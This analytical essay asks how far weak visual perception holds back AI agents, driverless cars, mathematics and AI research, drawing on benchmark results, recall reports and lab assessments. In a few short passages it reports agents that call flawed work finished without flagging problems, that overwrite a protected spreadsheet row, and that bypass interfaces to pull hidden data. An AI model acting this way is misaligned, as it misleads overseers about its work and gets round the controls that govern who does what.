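On short office tasks, the Anthropic researchers were about right. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, with only screenshots to work from. Three models scored 98% (*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved*, 2026). The company had planned to publish the tasks as a benchmark but couldn't find a fair way to make them hard enough to separate the best models on browser use.

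Patel's doubts have held up better for long projects. OpenAI's launch material shows Astra filling in a Form 1040, the main US income tax return, but Patel's test also includes a week of tracking down receipts and writing to people. His even odds for 2028 still look reasonable, or perhaps a little low given how quickly *OSWorld 2.0* scores are rising.

Some of his reasons have held up better than others. The shortage of recorded computer use didn't stop agents from passing the human score on OSWorld about a year later, though no lab has disclosed how much of the gain came from practice programs. Processing images did turn out to take a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. His best reason was the length of the tasks, since agents almost never finish the longest ones.

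### How much of the problem is still sight

*OSWorld* found that inaccurate clicks were the most common fault in the failures it examined. On the office tasks, five of the models that Artificial Analysis audited, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. But *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), which scored agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals, still lists click mistakes among the ways they fail. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on that test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

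Models have improved less at reading the screen than at clicking. In Artificial Analysis's audit of seven models, misread values caused 48% to 100% of each model's lost points. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line account for all the points that Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those that GPT-6 Astra lost. Astra scored 99.9% on the other 50 tasks.

Perception is therefore the main remaining weakness on these tasks, but the best models lose only about two points in a hundred to it. Even that small loss can matter, because the agents rarely detect their errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the task as done without mentioning any limitation. Retrying helps less than it would if the errors were random. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items that the model got wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on Humanity's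 First Exam showed the same kind of persistence.

Long jobs fail mostly for other reasons. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents forget instructions, miss messages that arrive while they work, guess when they should ask, and submit work without checking it. In the expense task, Claude Opus 4.7 gathered much of the right evidence but lost exact amounts and attachments before submitting the claim. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

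XLANG Lab also labelled the abilities that each task needs, and 42% of the tasks need visual and spatial precision. GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% partial credit on those, slightly more than its 49.5% overall. Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%, somewhat less than its overall score of about 49%. If sight were the main obstacle, both models should have done much worse on these tasks than on the rest.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and similarly found that poor planning and failure to check results were more common causes than errors in carrying out an action or locating something on the screen. Qian also found that 23 of the runs should not have counted as failures, because the scoring program had rejected a valid answer or the task was broken. A perfect score on these tests may therefore be impossible, however well an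 agent sees.

One visual failure on *OSWorld 2.0* happens because the screen changes before the agent's click arrives. A promotional pop-up drifts across a travel website while the agent is trying to make a booking. The agent correctly decides to click the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives. A person would close the pop-up easily. The agent needs to respond faster or predict where the button will be, and reading the screenshot more accurately wouldn't help. Only 6 of the 108 tasks involve a screen that keeps changing like this, so fixing the problem would raise the overall score only a little. It would matter more in work such as monitoring a live feed or playing a fast game.

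### Working without the screen

The simplest workaround for an agent's poor vision is to bypass the screen. Besides reading a web page's code, the agent can often use a program's application programming interface (API), which lets other software give the program instructions directly. It can also open a file and edit its contents with code.

Artificial Analysis measured how much models gain from using code tools instead of a browser on the same office tasks and files. The best models scored two to three points higher with code tools, which left almost no room for improvement. They must therefore have recovered most of the points they had lost on drawn lines, probably because the file stores where each line begins and ends.

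Code was also cheaper. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost about $0.09 with code and $0.17 in the browser, while one by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a set of longer banking tasks, code cut Terra's costs by about 80%. For ordinary office files, then, code is an adequate workaround and is better than operating the computer by looking at the screen.

An agent can't always avoid looking at the screen. The web version of Excel draws its grid as an image, so an agent that has only the browser can't read the cells from the page's source. Much business software has no API that the customer can use. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes screen use as a way to avoid building a separate connection for every application. The ability to use the screen becomes more valuable the older and less standard the software is.

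Agents that avoid the screen can also miss what it shows. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and APIs, while Opus 4.7 split its work evenly between those and the visible interface. GPT-5.5 did well when the data had a clear structure but less well when a rule appeared only on the screen. In one purchasing task, it edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 did not overwrite the row but missed an approval in another message.

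Some shortcuts are also unwelcome. Across 216 runs, these two models bypassed the user interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. An employer might accept such shortcuts in a spreadsheet but not in a bank's records, where the visible steps exist partly to control who does what.

Workarounds also have to be reliable, and METR notes that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On METR's curve with β at 0.6, the 98% horizon is about 90 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 20 minutes would mean a 98% horizon of about 13 seconds. The office results suggest that this estimate is too pessimistic for familiar programs, although those scores give partial credit and come from newer models. METR says that measuring horizons at 99% reliability would require far larger and cleaner sets of tasks.

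### Paid freelance work

All of these tests use tasks that researchers designed. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

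The share of projects on which agents succeed rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which makes it hard to argue that automating remote work must wait for a distant advance in perception. But agents still fail on most of the projects, and other evidence from ordinary work is also mixed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

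The index records whether a result was acceptable, but not how many of the failures were visual. Poor vision may not be the main reason work was rejected, because GPT-6 Astra did only as well as Claude Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects despite scoring 9 points higher on the everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense. But two models are too few to settle the matter, and Fable 5.2, which did about twice as well as either on the projects, had also improved sharply on vision tests since its previous version.

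## Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the longest-running example of a technology delayed by the limits of machine perception. A misjudged gap in traffic can't be sent back for revision like a poor freelance project. Part of the delay had other causes, though, so a forecaster who attributes all of it to perception will overestimate how long perception gaps will last in other fields.

### From demonstration to service

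In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. Another 25 years passed before the public could hail a car with nobody at the wheel. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, started in 2009 and opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023.

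Several forecasts about driverless cars have failed. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promised a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, according to Fortune (2025). In 2025 he said that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software would stop needing a supervising driver in customers' cars by the end of that year, according to Electrek. In December 2026, Kothari still called the customers' version "Supervised" in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

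A third forecast, in eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, was that Waymo would reach a million rides a week by early 2026 if it kept growing as it had from May 2023 to April 2025, when weekly rides rose from 10,000 to 250,000. The actual figure in November 2026 was a little over half a million (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

Musk's forecasts failed because the software wasn't good enough, but the eWeek projection mostly depended on adding more cars of a kind that already worked. Waymo's whole fleet is 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so each car already gives about 16 rides a day. At that rate, a million rides a week would take about 9,000 cars.

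### Waymo's safety record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 it estimates for people driving in the same areas. Its cars also had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At intersections, where a driver has to see crossing traffic and predict what it will do, they had 15 injury crashes, while people would have had about 404 over the same distance. These numbers give little support to the claim that poor perception still makes the cars dangerous on ordinary city streets.

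Waymo did the comparison itself, and its figures for human drivers exclude freeways and include an allowance for injury crashes that people never report to the police. IIHS made an independent estimate, counting only crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers did. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

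### Two freeway suspensions in one year

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and has had to stop twice since. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, describes the events behind the first stop. Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix six times in April 2026. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software on all 3,871 affected cars in June, and resumed in stages over the summer.

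The update didn't solve the problem. Rivers counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

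On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide but continued rides on city streets. The state wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

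Poor vision may not be why the cars drove into a row of cones. In its filing, Waymo said they had failed to recognise the construction zones, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Its other recalls include two clearer cases in which cars detected a hazard but responded badly, which better vision would not have prevented. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars that detected a flooded lane on a fast road might slow down but not stop.

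### Why rare events take so long

Driving software learns largely from examples, so it tends to still fail in situations that were rare in its training data. Suppose a car always fails in three situations, which come up once every 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 miles. At first it fails about every 900 miles. Engineers can collect 100 examples of the most common situation in 100,000 miles of driving, and fixing it raises the distance between failures to about 9,100 miles. Collecting 100 examples takes a million miles for the second situation and ten million for the third. Each tenfold improvement therefore takes ten times as much driving as the one before. Simulation can supply some of the missing examples, but mainly of situations that engineers already know about.

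This helps to explain why progress can look slow even while a company collects data faster every year. METR, in its comparison of time horizons across domains, estimated that Tesla's system was improving by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. The estimate uses the distance the software covers between disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over. At that rate, improving by a factor of *k* takes

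$$\frac{\log_2 k}{0.6}\ \text{years}.$$

Teslas drove about 340 miles between critical disengagements in July 2025, according to a crowd-sourced tracker cited by Fortune (2025). The table starts from that figure and compares Tesla's rate of improvement with the four-month doubling time METR found in software.

| Improvement | Miles between critical disengagements | Doublings | Time at Tesla's rate | Time if doubling every four months |
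|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3,400 | 3.3 | 5.5 years | 13 months |
| Hundredfold | 34,000 | 6.6 | 11.1 years | 27 months |

On this trend, Tesla's software would reach 3,400 miles between disengagements in early 2031 and 34,000 in 2036. According to IIHS figures, people drive about 246,000 miles between crashes serious enough to report. The two measures differ because many disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

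The trend is also less certain than a single number makes it look. Version 14.1 of the software appeared to go 20 times as far between critical disengagements as its predecessor, which is seven years of progress at METR's rate. Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse* describes how that distance then fell back to near the level of version 13 and stayed low. Drivers decide when to use the software and what to report, so some of these swings may have little to do with the software. METR thought the bigger problem was that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but didn't publish the data needed to estimate its rate of improvement. The 0.6 figure describes only Tesla's system and shouldn't be used to represent the whole field.

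### Getting round poor sight

Waymo deployed driverless cars without waiting for cameras to match human eyes. Its cars carry lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away, so the car can measure distance instead of judging it from an image. General-purpose models have to judge distance from images alone, which helps explain their persistent errors about depth.

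Waymo's cars also keep to roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Because the map already shows the lanes and traffic lights, the software can focus on detecting whatever is moving or has changed. The map helps least at roadworks, where the road has changed since it was mapped.

The company also limits where and when the cars drive, for example by giving up freeways. While it worked on a fix for the flooding problem, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA.

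Remote staff can help when a car gets stuck. After the spring incidents, Waymo gave them more scope to step in when a car enters a freeway construction zone. Remote help works best when the car can stop and wait. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 270 metres in ten seconds, so a helper who needs that long to understand the scene will often be too late.

Tesla's cars rely on cameras and have no lidar. This approach is appealing because a system that needs no special sensors or detailed maps could in principle drive anywhere, at lower cost.

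| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Judging distance | Lidar and other sensors | Camera images |
| Public rides with no supervisor in the car | Since 2020 | By mid-2026 |
| Miles driven that way | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Over 1 million by September 2026 |
| Robotaxi fleet | 4,488 | More than 1,300 |

The Tesla mileage comes from James (2026), *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, and the fleet size comes from Kothari. In August 2026, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, still reported only that the Austin cars seemed to be operating fully autonomously.

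So the route with more workarounds reached the public about six years earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Tesla also uses some workarounds. It restricts its robotaxis to certain areas, and some have needed help from remote operators. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts five such interventions in recent federal crash reports.

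Outsiders can't yet tell how safe Tesla's robotaxis are. In July the company said that they had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026), but the company itself decided which incidents were notable. An earlier count by Fortune (2026) found 14 crashes in Austin by mid-January, or about one every 57,000 miles. That looks far worse than the rate for human drivers, but robotaxi companies have to report minor collisions that people usually don't. IIHS judged that only 22% of the robotaxi crashes it examined were serious enough for a person to report.

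Tesla may still catch up with Waymo. It announced on December 2 that it had driven 10 million autonomous miles, about 18 months after its first robotaxi rides, while Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million. But Tesla didn't disclose how many of its miles were supervised, and it started with much better AI than Waymo had in 2009.

In terms of the delay formula, an adequate workaround for city driving arrived in 2020. Cameras alone were not good enough until years later, and may still not be. For a car that can drive anywhere in all conditions, neither the ability nor the workaround has arrived, and IIHS says no such vehicle exists.

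### Delays that better sight would not remove

A company has to drive a very long way before it can show that its cars are safe. By Waymo's estimate, people in its cities have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death. Suppose a new fleet has none. The chance that a fleet no safer than people would be this lucky falls to 5% after *m* million miles, where

$$e^{-0.21m} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad m \approx 14.3.$$

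A single serious crash would raise the distance needed from 14.3 million miles to about 23 million. In an early 2026 update, Waymo said that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover 14.3 million in under four weeks. At the pace of the company's first decade, that would have taken 14 years. Tesla's first million unsupervised miles were too few to provide the same evidence, however well its cars could see.

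Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant software updates make it difficult to draw firm conclusions about safety from miles driven on older versions. Most companies also keep their mileage private, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS thinks the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

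Regulation probably explains less of the delay than technical problems do. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which restrict them less than other states do. If permits had been the main obstacle, Tesla could have launched there years earlier. California's freeway order also followed repeated failures on the road, so technical faults are responsible for some of the delay it causes. Still, a regulator can keep a car off the road for months after engineers have fixed the fault.

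The public may also demand that driverless cars be more reliable than human drivers. Reimer expects that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. Raising the standard tenfold would add five and a half years at Tesla's measured rate of improvement.

The cost of building and running a fleet also limits how much driving driverless cars do. In the places and years that IIHS studied, people drove about 222 billion miles and Waymo's driverless cars drove about 50 million, or one mile in every 4,400. Those cars were already crashing less often than people. Limited service areas and the need to buy thousands of cars and equip them with expensive sensors kept the share down. A machine can therefore beat people at a job for years before it does enough of the work to affect the economy.

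### What carries over to other work

By METR's measure, Tesla's software was ahead of the best language models in mid-2025. Driving 340 miles at an average of 40 miles an hour takes 8.5 hours, which corresponds to a 50% time horizon of about six hours. GPT-5, released that summer, had a time horizon of just over two hours on software tasks. Programmers could get useful work out of GPT-5 because they could test its code, throw away the failures and ask again, whereas Tesla's software needed a person watching the road the whole time. By the same calculation, a human driver has a 50% chance of driving for about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work, without a reportable crash.

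Much of the wait for driverless cars was for a level of reliability that office work and research rarely demand from a single attempt. This is the best reason to think driving is a poor guide to AI in general. A model that misreads a chart can look again, run a check or pass the problem to a person, and it usually has minutes or hours to do so. A company can also start using a coding agent the day it is released, without getting a state permit or buying a fleet of cars.

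Self-driving was the only domain in METR's comparison with data from real use, which is one reason not to dismiss it altogether. The others were benchmarks, which are easy to run and score, and so easy to train on. Progress in driving may have looked slow partly because the real world is harder than a test. But agents have improved quickly on the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so progress on real work isn't always slow.

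Driving is a better guide to work where one wrong action does lasting harm. A robot that lifts patients has to judge a moving scene in real time and can't try again if a patient falls. An agent that sends payments doesn't have to judge a moving scene, but it too may be unable to undo a mistake. Developers of these systems can expect common cases to work long before rare ones do, and may have to start with limited uses and a person on call, as Waymo did when it started in a small area.

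## Mathematics and AI research done mostly in text

Mathematicians and most AI researchers work mainly with symbols, so their fields show how far AI can get while its sight is still weak. In the autumn of 2026, the best model correctly answered only about half of the questions about everyday scenes in Humanity's Sixth Sense, yet AI helped to settle the most famous open problem in mathematics that same season.

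### Proofs without pictures

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude, Anthropic's AI, got ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

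Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

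None of this work requires sight, because the problem, the proof and the check all consist of symbols. For instance, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model can write them as 2*a* and 2*b* and their sum as 2(*a* + *b*). Lean then checks that each line follows from earlier ones. A diagram may help a person find a proof, but the proof doesn't depend on it. Lev Pontryagin lost his sight at fourteen and still became one of the leading topologists of the twentieth century.

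Automatic checking also makes reinforcement learning easier, because in mathematics and programming a computer can often check which attempts succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this kind of training with much of the progress in both fields. So the proofs alone can't show whether AI benefits more from the absence of pictures or from the ease of checking. AI research is a better test, since much of it is text with no clear right answer.

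### Faster research at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

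The estimate is based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the 80% figure is taken literally, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, instead of 1.9 times. Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

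OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks that researchers give them, with nobody stepping in. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The kinds of task also changed over those months, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

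METR's curve, with β set to 0.6, roughly converts these percentages into time horizons. Both October figures imply a horizon of about two and a half hours, and the rise since March implies that the horizon doubled every 3.3 to 4 months.

The horizon on METR's own software tasks is much longer, at about a working week. In January 2026, the longest measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed then that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance that it would pass 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Growth has also sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The latest figure is about 110 days (3.6 months).

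The time horizon on OpenAI's research tasks seems to be growing about as fast as the one on METR's tasks, but it is about 16 times shorter. If it keeps growing at that pace, it would reach a working week between late 2027 and early 2028. These figures are crude because OpenAI estimates task lengths with an AI classifier, while METR mostly times people doing the tasks.

Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain much of the 16-fold difference, since both sets of tasks are mostly code and text. METR's tasks are self-contained, while real research tasks often depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a code base. METR also times people who are new to the task. Experienced staff would be faster, so a task rated at a week on METR's scale may take an OpenAI researcher much less than a week.

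### What the agents get wrong

OpenAI and METR haven't published a count of failures by cause, but success rates on different kinds of task give some indication of the causes. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the second group as complex inference coding, where inference means running a finished model.

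Poor visual perception is probably not the main problem, since agents did better at monitoring than at the serving code, which is entirely text and which they failed at three times in four. Monitoring is the more visual job, at least for a person, who watches curves on a screen for signs of trouble. But an agent can read the numbers behind those curves in a log. If a model's training loss reads 2.31, 2.30, 2.29 and then 4.80, the agent can find the spike without looking at the graph.

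METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. The second task helps separate sight from judgement because it involves only text and has no answer that a program can check.

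| Task | Result | Would better sight help? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success | A little, where the logs are incomplete |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% success | Hardly |
| Designing tests of AI | None useful to METR's staff | Hardly, unless the test uses images |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Worse than people | No |

The last column is an inference from the nature of each task. It fits interviews reported by The Rundown AI, in which OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". The researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The agents' judgement may therefore be improving too.

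Human guidance still matters on longer tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Some of the interventions may have corrected a misread chart, but vague goals and missing context more likely explain most of them.

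### The software feedback loop

If AI can do this research without good sight, it may speed up the research that improves sight. The software feedback loop has four steps:

1. A laboratory uses its current model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results.
2. Its researchers find better training methods sooner than they otherwise would.
3. These methods produce a better model from the same chips.
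4. The better model does more of the research, and the loop starts again.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She treats a model's capability as the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and computing power keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast as before to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If methods used to supply two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times.

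Better methods come from researchers' labour, *L*, and from computing power for experiments, *K*. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{L \times K}.$$

With *K* unchanged, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates that it takes roughly ten times as much, and Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

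OpenAI's survey of 101 staff suggests a much smaller effect. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without agents, then agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the company was different, but respondents should have been willing to give up far more than 40% of their team for a tenfold speed-up.

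The loop keeps accelerating only if each new model adds more research effort than is needed to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra writes that if this happens, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would rule out further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

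Suppose a gap in visual perception would have taken ten years to close at the old pace of research. If research runs steadily at twice that pace, the gap closes in five years. If it starts at twice the old pace and then doubles in speed every year, the gap closes in about two years and two months. A forecast that extrapolates vision progress at the old pace could therefore be years too late.

Vision research suits this kind of acceleration in one respect, because an agent can use tests with definite answers, such as Humanity's First Exam, to check whether a change to the training method helped. The strict score on that test's vision questions doubled between two versions of Claude Fable. Anthropic, which is also the company METR studied, hasn't disclosed whether automated research contributed.

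Video research suits text-based AI agents less well, because its experiments need so much computing power. An hour of film at its full frame rate comes to at least six million tokens. An agent may write the code for a new video encoder in an hour and then wait days for it to train. In Cotra's formula, extra labour can make up for some of the missing computing power, but a hundredfold increase in labour would produce only a tenfold increase in the rate of improvement. If the only way to judge an idea is to train a large model, extra labour helps even less.

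### What happens to the slow part

A job with one slow step speeds up less than its fast steps do. The rule for this carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. If a share *p* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}.$$

If AI makes 95 hours of a 100-hour project 20 times faster, those hours shrink to 4.75. The other five hours are unchanged, so the project takes 9.75 hours and is about ten times faster. If AI speeds up only 70 of the hours by the same factor, the project still takes 33.5 hours and is about three times faster.

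| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share is 20 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 20 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

In the 95% case, the slow five hours go from a twentieth of the project to just over half of it. In its September report, OpenAI expects that in practice, too, the least automatable tasks will take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

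AI's poor sight would therefore slow AI research only a little at first, and more as the rest of the work got faster. Suppose 5% of the work needs good sight and people keep doing it at their old speed. When AI makes the rest three times faster, research as a whole becomes 2.7 times faster. When the rest is 20 times faster, the whole is only about ten times faster. That is a large loss, but research at ten times its old speed could still transform the field long before AI sees well.

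Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. Labs would probably change it, for example by having agents save every result as a table as well as a chart, or by assigning more people to the visual work. Either change would reduce how much the agents' poor visual perception slows research.

### How much AI research needs sight

Epoch AI divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. Sight helps with several of these tasks. Researchers read graphs in papers, look through training images for bad examples, and judge whether a generated video looks right. Staff in data centres also have to find and replace faulty equipment.

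Much of this visual work can be done with text instead, since the numbers behind an internal chart are usually on the same computer. Someone who trains models to write code may need sight only occasionally, while someone who works on video generation may need it every day. At a laboratory that works mainly on language and code, tasks that need sight could plausibly take 2% to 10% of research time, but nobody has measured this.

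By Amdahl's law, AI can speed up a researcher's work tenfold only if no more than 10% of it stays at the old speed. If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, work that needs better sight than AI has can therefore make up at most 10% of the total. The 1.7-fold figure from OpenAI's survey would allow up to 60%, so this rough limit is only as reliable as the estimate of the speed-up.

Anthropic already has the data for a better answer. For the index described in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records in July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led about 26% of the work in August,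 meaning that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. That share was less than 1% in February, and Claude did none of the work entirely on its own in August.

Raters could mark whether each task on the same list needs images, only goes faster with them, or doesn't involve them. Weighting the answers by the hours people spend on each task would directly measure the share of work time in each category.

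An experiment would be more convincing than ratings. AI agents could attempt a sample of real research tasks with the usual images, with the images removed, and with each image replaced by an accurate description written by a person. The difference in success between the first two conditions would show how much the agents' current visual perception contributes. If agents did much better with the descriptions than with the images, poor visual perception would be holding the research back. If the descriptions made little difference, the failures would have another cause.

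### Research that has to touch the world

Other sciences depend more on perception. A biologist checks under a microscope whether cells are healthy, and notices when a sample is the wrong colour. General-purpose models aren't yet reliable at this. The best one scored 64% on the scientific images in VIALS-AA. But some evidence arrives as text, such as the strings of letters from a DNA sequencer, which suit a language model much better than a photograph of a culture dish does.

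Even with perfect vision, an AI would have to wait for laboratory experiments to finish. Suppose an experiment takes ten days: six for cells to grow, two for handling and inspecting them, and two for planning and analysis. Making the planning and analysis 20 times faster would cut the total to 8.1 days. If robots could see well enough to do the handling and inspection 20 times faster too, the total would fall to 6.2 days, six of them for growth. The laboratory could run more experiments at once, but it would need more equipment, and an experiment that depended on another's result couldn't start until that result was in.

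Robotics research has a similar problem, because a robot learning to fold shirts has to practise folding them. Simulation lets it practise faster than real time, but the practice is only as good as the simulator's model of cloth. Chip factories also depend heavily on inspection, but they use specialised instruments to measure features far too small for the eye to see, so they don't have to wait for general-purpose models with human-like vision. Their delays come more from the manufacturing itself, since an advanced chip can take three months to go through all its processing steps.

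AI research depends on those factories for its computing power. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that faster coding mostly shifts the bottleneck to computing, since testing each new idea still takes cluster time and power. Erdil doubts that the feedback loop can go far on software alone, partly for the same reason.

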